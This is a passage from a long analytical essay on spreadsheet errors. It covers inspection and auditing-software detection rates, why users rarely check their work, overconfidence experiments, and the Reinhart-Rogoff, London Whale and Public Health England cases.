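The pattern is similar for program code, although people find fewer errors there. Panko cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Three people inspecting independently would have found 54% between them. An article in Communications of the ACM gives two researchers' estimates of the share a single inspector finds. One estimated 26% and recommended at least two independent readers, and the other estimated 33% and recommended at least three. The article also cites a finding that meetings are as effective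 as having the same people read separately. Together with the results from Panko's groups, this is fairly good evidence that the benefit of a team comes from the separate readings, and that a shared list can replace the meeting.

### Formal code inspection

Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with a known right answer. Panko argues that this seldom works for spreadsheets, because nobody has a right answer to compare with. Often the only practical way to calculate one is to build another spreadsheet. Panko therefore recommends formal code inspection, in which a team reads every line. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the 1970s.

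A moderator first chooses the inspectors, typically three or four, and prepares the material. The team then meets for a briefing and goes through the module line by line, so that everyone understands what each part is for. Next, each inspector studies the module alone. Fagan meant this step only for understanding the code, but people now find most of the errors during it. Panko advises a pace of about 100 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour, because people find fewer errors when they read faster or get tired. Teams therefore have to inspect a large program in pieces.

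The inspectors then pool their findings in a meeting or online, decide which are real errors, and rate their severity. They do not discuss fixes. The developer corrects the errors afterwards, and someone checks the corrections. The team also records the time spent and the errors found so the company can improve the procedure.

The limit on inspection speed is based on figures such as Russell's. Russell found that inspectors reported errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour but only 0.8% at 750. Basili and Perricone's figures fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200. Some of that decline may have occurred because inspectors slowed down when the code was bad. Even at a careful pace, a round of team inspection finds only 60% to 80% of the errors in a module, so software companies add further rounds and other tests. According to Panko, the error rate after these inspections and tests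 falls from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.3%.

Jones (1998) studied 84 software projects in 27 organisations and found that testing of all kinds took 27% to 34% of development resources. In every case the people involved said they had spent too little time on it. Panko gives higher figures, but cites the same 2004 article for 25% to 40% in one paper and 40% to 60% in another, so Jones's range is safer to use. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspection works but uncertainty about whether it is worth its cost.

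The time needed to inspect a spreadsheet depends on whether inspectors read all the formulas or only the unique ones. At 100 formulas an hour each, three inspectors would need a combined three to six hours, plus meetings, to read the 105 or 193 unique formulas in the Tuck group's median file. Reading all 1,294 formulas would take them about 39 hours in total. Aurigemma and Panko say that commercial inspections take about 50 hours per person with a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours of work for one spreadsheet.

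### What auditing software finds

Auditing software is much cheaper than a team. The Tuck group's protocol relied on two programs. XL Analyst summarizes warning signs for the whole workbook. Spreadsheet Professional runs 25 tests on the cells and draws a map of each sheet. The map marks every cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. If someone had typed 720 over the formula for the cost of lava rock, the map would show a number next to a formula in a row where both cells should match.

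Powell and colleagues recorded how their auditors found each of the 483 errors in the first audit. The maps led to 44% of them, Spreadsheet Professional's tests to 34%, reading the remaining formulas to 18% and XL Analyst to 3%. The auditors found few errors by varying the inputs to see how the results changed, partly because they often could not tell which numbers were inputs. The group had expected this method to work well.

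Of the tests' 62,719 flags, 90% were false alarms, and the tests missed 64% of the cells that did contain errors. Some tests were much better than others. When Spreadsheet Professional warned that a formula referred to a blank cell, the reference was wrong 90% of the time. That test would have caught the missing dollar signs in the wall spreadsheet. The auditors also recorded 13 omissions, all of them factors missing from a formula. They found eight of these using the maps, five by reading, and none through the tests.

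Aurigemma and Panko got a very different result with errors that people had made naturally. Students had built two-year income forecasts, and 44 of their spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students, each reading one spreadsheet without software, found 54 of the errors (56%). Five more students ran Spreadsheet Professional's tests and Excel's error checker on the same files. They already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether a flag would have helped an inspector. Out of 970 chances (97 errors, each checked by five students with two programs), they recorded five useful flags, or 0.5%.

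That percentage understates the software's performance a little. Running the same program five times on the same file should produce the same flags each time, but all five useful ones came from a single student. On that student's generous reading, the two programs together pointed to five of the 97 errors, or 5%, which is still very poor. Most of the errors were planning mistakes, meaning the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. The resulting formula may be perfectly regular, so a program has nothing to flag. People also found these errors harder to catch, finding 48% of them compared with 69% of errors in carrying out a correct plan.

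The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aurigemma and Panko did not test maps, which were the Tuck auditors' best tool. Maps also depend on a person to look at them and notice that something is out of place. The 18% for reading is a poor measure of how well reading works, because the auditors did it last, after the other methods had found the easier errors. The Tuck percentages are shares of the errors that the auditors found, so if they overlooked many planning errors, the percentages make the software look better than it was. Aurigemma and Panko think this likely, since the auditors worked quickly and had no explanation from the builders. The lack of an explanation seems the stronger objection, because at an average of 3.25 hours per file, the auditors would have checked a median spreadsheet's unique formulas at no more than about 60 an hour, which is within Fagan's limits.

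Tests on planted errors can overstate how well auditing software works. In a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara, the best program caught 84% of 17 planted errors. But Nixon planted the errors and then ran most of the programs himself, and Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the errors were just the kinds such programs look for.

Measuring what the software adds would require auditors to check the same files with and without it. *Auditing spreadsheets: With or without a tool?* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) reports auditors' opinions instead of such a comparison. Eight auditors at a large Dutch accounting firm gave their views after a presentation of PerfectXL, a program that a company founded by Hermans was still developing. Five liked the maps, but only three were positive about the feature that marks risky areas. One auditor who welcomed the colour coding said, "When you see a sheet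 that is green, then it will be correct." Given the detection rates above, relying on the program in this way would be dangerous.

### Errors fixed and added during use

People also come across errors simply by using a spreadsheet. Teo and Tan's 1997 experiment, in which 70 students built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its assumptions, gives some idea of how often. Powell and colleagues report that only 13 students corrected any errors in the second exercise. They removed 39% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the logic errors and omissions.

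The students also made new errors. If the percentages in Powell and colleagues' summary are shares of the first count, the new errors equalled 49% of the original number for mechanical errors, 30% for logic errors and 65% for omissions. Every 100 mechanical errors would then have become 110, and every 100 omissions would have become 135, while the number of logic errors would have stayed the same. One round of changes by students is weak evidence about a budget that a department uses every month for years. But it shows that a file can be worse after someone revises it, so an inspection covers only the version that the inspector read.

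### Relying on one reviewer

Many organisations have one person review work before it goes out. Suppose again that 40 of 100 spreadsheets are wrong, with one error each, and that a reviewer reads all 100, finds 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms. The reviewer sends back 24 spreadsheets and passes 76, of which 16 are wrong, so a spreadsheet that has passed review has a 21% chance of being wrong. If three people read separately, pool their lists and together find 83% of the errors, which is Panko's figure, the chance falls to about 10%. If the errors are hard ones and a single reviewer finds only 31% of them, the chance is 32%, not much better than the 40% before review.

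Office reviewers may do better or worse than this. They may know the business and can question the builder, which most participants in the experiments could not do. But they also face much larger files, often with less time per formula. I would not expect these differences to cancel out exactly, and none of these experiments measured their combined effect.

A second reader adds most when they read alone and have different training from the first, as an accountant and an engineer would, because two people with the same training are likely to miss the same errors. To guard against omissions, it is safer for the reviewer to list the items the wall's cost should include before opening the file. Someone who forgot the second worker when building the spreadsheet will also leave that worker out when explaining it, and the reviewer may then accept a labour formula that matches the explanation.

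## Why users seldom check

Few spreadsheets get a review that careful. The checking rate, *c* in the earlier arithmetic, is hard to measure, and nearly all the evidence about it is self-reported. Almost everyone says they check whether the result is plausible, but fewer than half say they read the formulas.

### What people say they do

*Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, 2005) reports interviews with 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in companies, government and non-profit organisations. The researchers found the interviewees through personal and institutional contacts, partly because people may be wary of admitting bad decisions to a stranger. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors.

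Of the 45 interviewees, 43 (96%) relied on a plausibility check, which the paper calls a "sniff test" or "gut check". Review by someone other than the builder was also common, at 73%. Only 13% used test cases, and 7% used auditing software. One interviewee explained that "formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason", and the reason was usually a number that looked wrong. The 73% figure therefore shows little about how closely the reviewers looked. Almost none of the interviewees spent even the minimum checking time recommended by an earlier study, so many of these reviews may have been a second plausibility check.

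Many interviewees knew that plausibility checks can fail. One analyst found a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which removed a large part of the analysis, but the result had already passed many such checks.

The Tuck group surveyed a much larger number of people online. The Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2006) reports answers from 1,597 people. To test a spreadsheet, 67% used common sense, the most popular method. About 46% tried extreme inputs, and the same share examined formulas individually. Among those who said how much time they gave to testing, 83% put it at 10% or less. That looks low beside the roughly 30% that software projects spend, although the survey summary does not make clear what total the respondents'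 percentages are based on.

Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, identified two groups in the survey, each about a tenth of the total. One group had limited expertise and built small spreadsheets that were not critical to their work. The other consisted of self-described experts who built large, critical ones.

| How often they test | Limited expertise, small files | High expertise, large critical files | All respondents |
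|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 8% | 54% | 24% |
| Usually | 18% | 26% | 27% |
| Sometimes | 33% | 19% | 32% |
| Never | 41% | 2% | 17% |

These figures probably overstate how much checking happens in a typical office. The group invited about 7,000 Tuck graduates, of whom 770 replied, and about 20,000 people on the mailing lists of two companies that sell spreadsheet add-ins, of whom 509 replied. People who volunteer to answer 67 questions about spreadsheets are likely to care about them more than most, and Baker and colleagues do not claim that the respondents were typical. Scientists may check each other's spreadsheets even less often. Discover magazine describes a small survey of researchers in which only 20% had colleagues check their spreadsheets for errors, and most either did all the testing themselves or did none.

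Employers seldom require much checking either. In the Tuck survey, 66% of respondents said their organisation had no standards for spreadsheets, and another 24% said it had only informal guidelines. When asked whether people followed the standards, half of those who answered did not know. Rittweger and Langan found controls more often in an Irish survey on financial reporting, where 59% of participants reported a policy that covered matters such as access and validation. But they concluded that most organisations did not apply their policies rigorously.

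Panko and Ordway (2008) write in *Sarbanes-Oxley* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on financial reporting, finally forced corporations to examine whether their spreadsheets were valid. But only 13% of the Tuck respondents said that awareness of spreadsheet risk in their organisation had grown since the law, while 36% said it had not and the rest did not know.

### Overconfidence

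People who are sure a spreadsheet is right have little reason to check it. In 1987, Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced users build three spreadsheets each. Panko's *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* reports that all nine made at least one error, but on average they described themselves as "quite confident" that their work was accurate. Panko says 63% of the spreadsheets were incorrect, while another summary of the experiment puts the figure at 44%.

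"Quite confident" was only four on a five-point scale and might mean moderate confidence, so Panko asked for a probability instead. In the first of two experiments, 80 business students built a two-year income statement, 35 of them alone and 45 in groups of three, and then estimated the chance that they had made an error.

People who had worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that their spreadsheet was wrong, and half of them estimated 10% or less. 86% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Groups did much better, with 27% of their spreadsheets wrong, but their members estimated the chance at only 13%. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked which of the solo workers thought their own spreadsheet was right, well over half of them raised their hands.

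This is strong evidence that students are overconfident, but weaker evidence about why people do not check, because neither experiment measured checking. In *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development*, Thorne and Ball (2008) argue that overconfident developers will not test or even question their work. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of it. Besides, a contractor who believed that 18% of bids were wrong would still have good reason to look at the formulas before sending a bid to a customer.

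People may also not realize what their estimate of the error rate per cell implies for a whole spreadsheet. In Panko's second experiment, students put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average. At that rate, the 25-cell Wall spreadsheet would have a 96% chance of containing an error, yet the average estimate for a whole spreadsheet never rose above 60%, even among students who had just read a warning.

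### Missing feedback

Experience could correct overconfidence if people found out how often they were wrong. Panko describes research by Wagenaar and Keren in which expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, judged their chances well. Blackjack dealers were no better at this than lay people, because they deal the next hand without needing to think about how the last one went.

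A spreadsheet builder's position is much like the dealer's. If the person who prices the wall forgets the second worker, the $1,310.40 bid goes to the customer with no sign of a mistake. Weeks later, the contractor may notice that the job made almost no money, but could as easily blame slow work or bad weather. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko calls this unawareness of most of one's own mistakes "error blindness". Skipping the check also has an immediate reward, because the work is finished sooner. Panko compares this to speeding, which rarely causes an accident and usually gets the driver there earlier.

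Catching errors can make people less careful. Panko cites a 1986 simulation in which skilled ships' officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident each time they avoided a collision. Someone who catches three slips while building a spreadsheet may likewise conclude that they are good at catching slips. Consistent with this, the students in the second experiment estimated their chance of error at 49% before they started and 38% after they finished. But Panko did not record how many errors each student caught, so the drop could also mean that the tasks felt easier than expected.

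The errors that people catch are also a biased sample. In *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems*, Grossman (2008) calls the habit of investigating only unexpected results "expectation bias". A builder with this habit learns that errors produce strange numbers and that a number that looks right probably is. Grossman adds that people who do investigate tend to stop once the number looks acceptable, although the file may still contain a second mistake. Both observations come from conversations with students and spreadsheet users, not from an experiment, but they fit the interviews closely.

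Years of use do little to fix this. In *Spreadsheet Engineering*, Grossman (2002) borrows a distinction from Gerald Weinberg's book on the psychology of programming. When a program fails, an amateur wants to get past the problem, while a professional wants to understand it. Most spreadsheet users are amateurs in this sense, so a decade of preparing budgets teaches them a great deal about budgeting but little about how often they make errors. That would explain why more experienced people in Galletta's experiment worked faster but found no more errors.

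Organisations may learn very little even from the errors they discover. The managers whom Caulkins and colleagues interviewed commonly corrected the error and did nothing else, although 40% also looked for related errors. One person threw away the computer, believing the hardware was to blame.

### Familiar spreadsheets

Long use can also make people confident in a spreadsheet. Several analysts told Caulkins and colleagues that files they had used repeatedly without trouble could no longer contain any errors. This reasoning has some merit, because each use gives someone a chance to notice a problem. The Tuck group similarly suggests that builders fix the errors in results they care about.

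Repeated use is stronger evidence that a spreadsheet is correct when an error would be easy to notice. Suppose each monthly use gives a 10% chance that someone will notice a particular mistake. After a year, the chance that nobody has noticed it is 0.9^12, or about 28%. If nothing in the file or the results would ever reveal the mistake, that chance is still 100% after ten years. The forgotten worker is close to this case. The analysts could also have been right about every past result and wrong about the next one, as with the textbook tax formula that works until the firm makes a loss.

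In the same study, 49% of people had met errors that came from reusing an old spreadsheet. One large non-profit had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet for calculating return on investment, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. One interviewee inherited a model with a page of assumptions that was no longer connected to the calculations. Anyone who changed a number on that page and saw a reasonable result would not have known that the change had no effect.

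### Long, neat spreadsheets

A spreadsheet's appearance also affects how much people trust it. In 1996 Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people spreadsheets that were either short or long and either well or poorly formatted. According to Panko's summary, people had substantially more confidence in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any of the others. If anything, they should have trusted it less than the short, well-formatted one, because more formulas mean more chances for error.

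Panko offers two explanations. The estimates for single cells suggest that people may not understand how small error rates add up. Or people may see a spreadsheet too big to check easily, take its neat formatting as a sign of care, and stop thinking about it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and Panko presents the second as speculation.

Neatness is some evidence of care. In the Tuck group's second audit, all five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm were free of errors, and Powell and colleagues describe them as "works of art" that were well documented and easy to understand. The group also lists a chaotic layout among the signs that a file probably has errors. These signs reflect how the builder arranged the calculation. Borders, colours and aligned decimals are much weaker evidence, because a builder can add them to any spreadsheet in a few minutes, whether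 or not it is correct.

### Tedium, deadlines and nobody in charge

Reading formulas is unpleasant work. A senior analyst told Caulkins and colleagues that checking another person's cells is "a very tedious process", especially when a formula refers to a cell that refers to another cell. Panko suggests that people find such sustained attention so hard that they may persuade themselves it is unnecessary, much as some seriously ill patients deny they need treatment. If so, the overconfidence that keeps users from checking comes partly from their reluctance to check. Nobody has tested this idea on spreadsheet users.

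Deadlines also leave little time for checking. When the Tuck group asked the 25 builders in its second audit what kept them from making better spreadsheets, they mentioned time pressure most often. Most of them did no testing as such. A government analyst in the interviews often had as little as half an hour to create or change a spreadsheet. Errors sometimes turned up afterwards, but being on time mattered most. A team inspection would take several hours of work even for a file of median size.

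At least eight interviewees described situations in which the most important files got the least attention. Executives did one-off analyses for big decisions without anyone reviewing them. Few people could open confidential spreadsheets, so few could review them. Big decisions also often came with tight deadlines.

Checking is also often not assigned to anyone in particular. When respondents to the Tuck survey were asked who in their organisation was responsible for managing the risks from spreadsheets, 48% of those who answered did not know, 20% named the developer, 15% the user and 11% the manager. If the developer expects the user to notice mistakes and the user assumes that the developer has tested the file, it goes unchecked, even though each may be acting sensibly from their own point of view.

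Some managers had reasons for leaving things this way. One resisted an auditor's recommendation to hire more staff to check spreadsheets because there was no money for it. People in small workplaces worried that a formal policy would suggest they didn't trust their colleagues. But most had not weighed the drawbacks of a policy, and essentially said that they had never thought about having one and that it sounded good.

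### Does a warning help?

If overconfidence makes people careless, telling them how often others make errors should make them more careful. Panko's second experiment tested this on 55 students, who each built the Wall spreadsheet and a slightly harder version of the income statement. Before they began, 28 read a warning in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the Wall task. The other 27 got no warning.

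| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: expected chance of error, before building | 40% | 60% |
| Income statement: expected chance of error, after building | 30% | 52% |
| Income statement: actually wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: expected chance of error, before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: expected chance of error, after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: actually wrong | 52% | 46% |
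| Both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning lowered confidence at the start. Across both tasks, the expected chance of error averaged 56% with the warning and 37% without it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.008). By the end, the averages were 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer significant. On the Wall task, the effect on confidence had almost disappeared.

The main result is that 25% of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others. Panko reports a *z* of 1.78, meaning that the difference was 1.78 times the size that random variation would typically produce. Panko also writes that this was significant "at the 0.40 level", which would be too weak to count as significant, but 0.40 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.040. The paper's results table has 0.040, and a *z* of 1.78 corresponds to about 0.04 in a test that looks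 only for an improvement. A test that also looks for harm from the warning gives about 0.075, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even that is a little generous, because the percentages stand for two students out of 27 and seven out of 28. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of 0.08 for an improvement and 0.14 for a difference in either direction. The experiment is a promising pilot, but it would be unwise to rely on the more-than-threefold improvement that Panko emphasises, particularly since the share of wrong Wall spreadsheets barely changed.

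The experiment also does not show whether the warned students checked more or simply built their spreadsheets more slowly. Panko acknowledges that it could not show whether they would test their work in future, and proposes giving people a series of tasks with detailed feedback on their own errors after each one. Research on general-knowledge questions suggests that such feedback reduces overconfidence more reliably than a statistic about other people.

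### The case for tolerating errors

Not checking isn't always a failing, according to Grossman, who wrote in 2002 that tolerating spreadsheet errors is "not necessarily foolish or even irrational" but depends on the degree of error and the perceived risk. Caulkins and colleagues quote the remark with some sympathy. Grossman gives the full argument in the paper on accuracy, basing it on three points about what spreadsheets are for.

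Many spreadsheets need only a rough answer. A company that wants to know whether an investment will earn well below, about the same as, or well above its required rate of return can tolerate a sizeable error. A forecast's inputs may also be so poor that perfect formulas would make little difference. Checking formulas also takes time from other work. Someone who spends a week removing every error may end up with a spreadsheet that "perfectly processes low-quality inputs through an inadequate model". In the wall example, an hour spent confirming that the crew needs three days could be more useful than an hour rereading the multiplication. Grossman points out that the alternative to an imperfect spreadsheet is often no analysis at all.

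This is a good objection to treating every error as a serious failure. It applies best to exploratory models, and Grossman accepts that perfection may be the right standard for something like a value added tax payment. It is also an argument for spending limited effort well, but it does not show that people do so, and Grossman's own account of expectation bias gives reasons to doubt that they do.

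Many of the managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed made a different argument, that spreadsheets are only one input to the decisions people make. A financial executive described quantitative analysis as only "the first 75% of a decision". On this view, an experienced manager will notice a wildly wrong result, and a small error will seldom change a decision. Of the 44 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences of errors. Another ten used spreadsheets to inform important decisions but were not greatly worried, and nine did not use them for such decisions. Most interviewees could name a loss or bad decision that an error had caused, and the researchers heard of managers who had lost their jobs over such errors. But nobody thought the share of decisions that were bad came close to the share of spreadsheets that were flawed.

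That last observation deserves weight, since errors in a third or more of spreadsheets evidently do not ruin a third of decisions. But it is flawed evidence that judgement catches the dangerous errors, for the same reason that the analysts' faith in familiar files is flawed. Managers can report only the errors that somebody found. A manager who approved a bad contract because of a plausible wrong number, and never discovered the error, would tell an interviewer that plausibility checks work. The argument also fails where nobody reviews the spreadsheet's output before it takes effect, as when a spreadsheet generates bills automatically.

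The builders in the Tuck group's second audit provide more direct evidence. Many were not especially surprised when the auditors pointed out errors. Some said they had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but that it gave the right answer, and others said that the result was close enough or that nobody used it any more. Their accounts are partly supported by the measurements, since most of the errors had little or no effect on the results, but four changed a result by more than 100%. It is also easy to claim afterwards to have known about an error. Powell and colleagues found that most builders recognised an error quickly once someone pointed to it, so in many cases they had the knowledge to find it but had not looked.

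### Telling tolerance from neglect

A sensible person checks when the expected saving is greater than the cost. Suppose a mistake in a wall bid costs the contractor $374, the amount that forgetting a worker takes off the lava rock bid, and a check finds 60% of mistakes. If 40% of bids are wrong, checking one saves an average of 0.40 × 0.60 × $374, or about $90. A contractor who believes that only 18% are wrong will estimate the saving at about $40. If the check takes $60 worth of someone's time, this contractor will skip it, reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate of the error rate. Overconfidence and reasonable tolerance can therefore both contribute to the same decision.

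If people tolerate errors sensibly, they should check more when more is at stake. The evidence on whether they do is conflicting. In the Tuck survey, 54% of the experts with large, critical files always tested them, compared with 8% of the group with small, less important ones. But the groups also differed in skill and file size, and the figures are self-reported. When the same research team looked at actual files, they had the impression that quality bore little relation to risk, and the interviews include cases where important files got less review than others. People who work on critical spreadsheets may well test more often, but still not enough for the risk.

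A better study would ask builders, before any audit, how accurate each main result must be and how accurate they believe it is. Auditors would then measure the errors. If most fell within the builders' limits, Grossman's view would look right. If many did not, the builders' tolerance of errors would be based on a mistake. The Tuck group came close to this design but heard the builders' views on accuracy only after showing them the errors. Panko's proposed feedback study could complement this one if it also recorded how much people checked. Someone who skips checks because they consider the risk acceptable should start checking after learning that the risk is several times higher than they thought, at least when the file matters.

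## Four well-known failures and how they came to light

In public failures, a critic, a lawsuit or an official inquiry sometimes opens a file that would normally stay private, so outsiders can trace a wrong number to the decision it influenced. Four such cases are well documented. The spreadsheet's share of the harm varies greatly among them, though people usually blame each case on a spreadsheet.

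### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They sorted each country's years into four groups by public debt relative to GDP. Growth averaged between about 3% and 4% a year in the three groups with lower debt, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP.

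Politicians who wanted to cut public spending often cited the result. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited it as the only evidence of how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn of the European Commission also relied on it.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried repeatedly to reproduce the numbers and failed. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes one of Herndon's supervisors, Robert Pollin, whose first thought was "he's got to be wrong". Pollin and Michael Ash pressed their student for about a month before they were convinced. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013.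 Eleven days later, on 15 April, the three critics posted their paper, exposing an error that had lasted more than three years.

The formulas for the averages covered rows 30 to 44, but the data ran to row 49. The five omitted rows held the data for Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. A second set of formulas, for data going back to 1790, also stopped five rows early and left out the same countries. Anyone who clicked on one of these cells and looked down the column could have seen the problem, but the file was not public.

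The range error became famous, yet it did little to the result. In the published version of their critique, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, list the countries whose debt ever exceeded 90% of GDP in the postwar data:

| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years | Figure in the 2010 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | none |
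| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | none |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | none |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

Austria and Denmark are not on the list, so leaving them out could not affect this group. Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded the high-debt years of Australia and Canada on purpose. The range error therefore removed only Belgium from the average.

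New Zealand matters much more. Its growth rates were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in the years from 1946 to 1949, and −7.6% in 1951. Reinhart and Rogoff left out 1946 to 1949 but kept 1951. They also gave every country the same weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Someone also miscopied −7.6% as −7.9%, which lowered the average by only about 0.04 percentage points but changed the rounded figure from 0.0% to −0.1%.

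Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average for each combination of problems. With the miscopied number corrected, their results show what a single repair would have achieved:

| Repair | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Correct the range only | 0.3% |
| Restore the excluded years only | 1.4% |
| Weight by years instead of countries only | 1.7% |
| All three | 2.2% |

If the formula had covered all 20 countries, the paper would have reported growth of 0.3% instead of −0.1%, compared with roughly 3% in the group below, so its conclusion would have looked almost the same. Most of the error came from the exclusions and the weighting in combination. With all the years restored, weighting by country gives 1.9%, close to the critics' 2.2%.

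Neither choice is a spreadsheet error, and there is at least a case for the weighting. As the critics concede, growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 British years carry less information than 19 unrelated observations would. The exclusions are harder to defend. Reinhart and Rogoff kept the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its economy shrank in three of those four years as it demobilised, but left out three countries with mostly strong growth in the same period.

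Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range error at once. They denied selecting data to suit their thesis, saying that their debt dataset still had gaps in 2010, and they defended the weighting as conventional. They also said that in public they had always used medians, which extreme years distort less, and that these showed growth about one percentage point lower above the threshold. But the medians came from the same faulty ranges. In their correction of 5 May 2013, which kept equal weights for countries, median growth fell from 2.9% in the 60–90% group to 2.5% above 90%, compared with a fall from 2.9% to 1.6% in the original paper. The critics' weighting gives a slightly larger fall than the correction, to 2.3%.

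The paper's effect on policy is hard to judge because governments had other reasons to cut spending after the financial crisis. The five missing rows explain very little of whatever influence it had.

### The London Whale's risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of the London traders, the London Whale. The main sources are the bank's task force report of January 2013 and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which a US Senate subcommittee published that March.

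The spreadsheet calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose. At JPMorgan, this was the loss the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, writes that the office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row in January 2012 and switched to a new model on 30 January. The estimate immediately fell by half. Senate investigators put the VaR for 27 January at $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

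The new model ran through a series of Excel files, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. One step was supposed to measure a rate's change relative to its average. The task force found that the spreadsheet had subtracted the old rate from the new one and then "divided by their sum instead of their average", as quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013). The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so each change came out half as large as it should have been.

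Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 104 on a bad day, the kind that happens one day in 20. The change is 4 and the average is 102, so the rate has risen by 3.9%. The faulty spreadsheet divides by the sum, 204, and gives 2.0%. If a position loses $25 million for every 1% rise, the bank loses $98 million that day. Its VaR should therefore be $98 million, but the spreadsheet gives $49 million. Under a limit of $90 million, a trader with the correct figure would have to sell, while one with the faulty figure could nearly double the position.

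In *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, Campbell (2016) explains the mistake in much the same way and concludes that it made the risk look significantly smaller than it was. The task force was more cautious, writing that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but that nobody could tell by how much, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument.

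Suppose the same trader also holds a hedge that gains $60 million on the bad day, so the true net loss is $38 million. If the error halves both movements, the estimated loss is $19 million. If it halves only the hedge's gain, the estimate is $98 million minus $30 million, or $68 million, which is too high.

The fall in VaR on 30 January therefore does not measure the size of the formula error, even though both involve a factor of two. The bank had designed the new model to give a lower estimate, and the formula was only one of the things wrong with it. In the first-quarter figures in GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank first reported a VaR of $67 million for the office, then $129 million after going back to the old method. That $62 million difference also reflects all the differences between the two models, not just the formula error.

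JPMorgan's Model Review Group, whose job was to catch such mistakes, approved the model in January 2012. It knew that the model depended on manual spreadsheets, but approved it on the understanding that the office would automate it. The task force thought that pressure over the limit might have hurried the review. The group found the division error only after the losses, when it reviewed the model again and also learned that the office had never automated it. The bank used the model for about 14 weeks before dropping it in May, but the task force could not establish when the error entered the file.

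Everyone expected the VaR to fall, and the lower figure solved the problem of the breached limit, so halving overnight didn't attract the attention it normally would. This fits Grossman's expectation bias. An error that doubled the VaR would have stopped the traders and given them a strong reason to look for it.

The division error hid risk but did not create the positions. The traders had built a large portfolio before January, and by the Senate's account they tripled it, from $51 billion to $157 billion, in the first quarter of 2012. A correct VaR might have forced an earlier argument about this growth, or it might have changed nothing. Even without a corrected spreadsheet, managers could see that the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, and they mostly responded by raising or disputing the limits.

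US regulators then ordered JPMorgan Chase to improve its controls. The bank told investors that its own task force and a board committee had recommended many of the same actions, and that it had already begun to carry them out.

### England's missing COVID-19 cases

The third case involved missing data rather than a wrong formula. On 4 October 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, announced that it had left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October. More importantly, it had not passed these cases to the contact tracers, who phoned infected people and warned their recent contacts.

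Laboratories sent their results as plain text files, which have no limit on length. According to a BBC News article of 5 October 2020, the agency had set up an automatic process that loaded these files into Excel templates in the old XLS format. An XLS sheet has 65,536 rows, whereas the format that replaced it in 2007 has more than a million. Because each case took up many rows, a template could hold only about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped any beyond that.

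The process had worked while infections were low. As they rose in September, more files exceeded the limit. The agency missed 957 cases on 25 September, none on 28 September and 4,786 on 2 October. The earlier successes were no evidence that the process was safe, because they all came on days with fewer cases.

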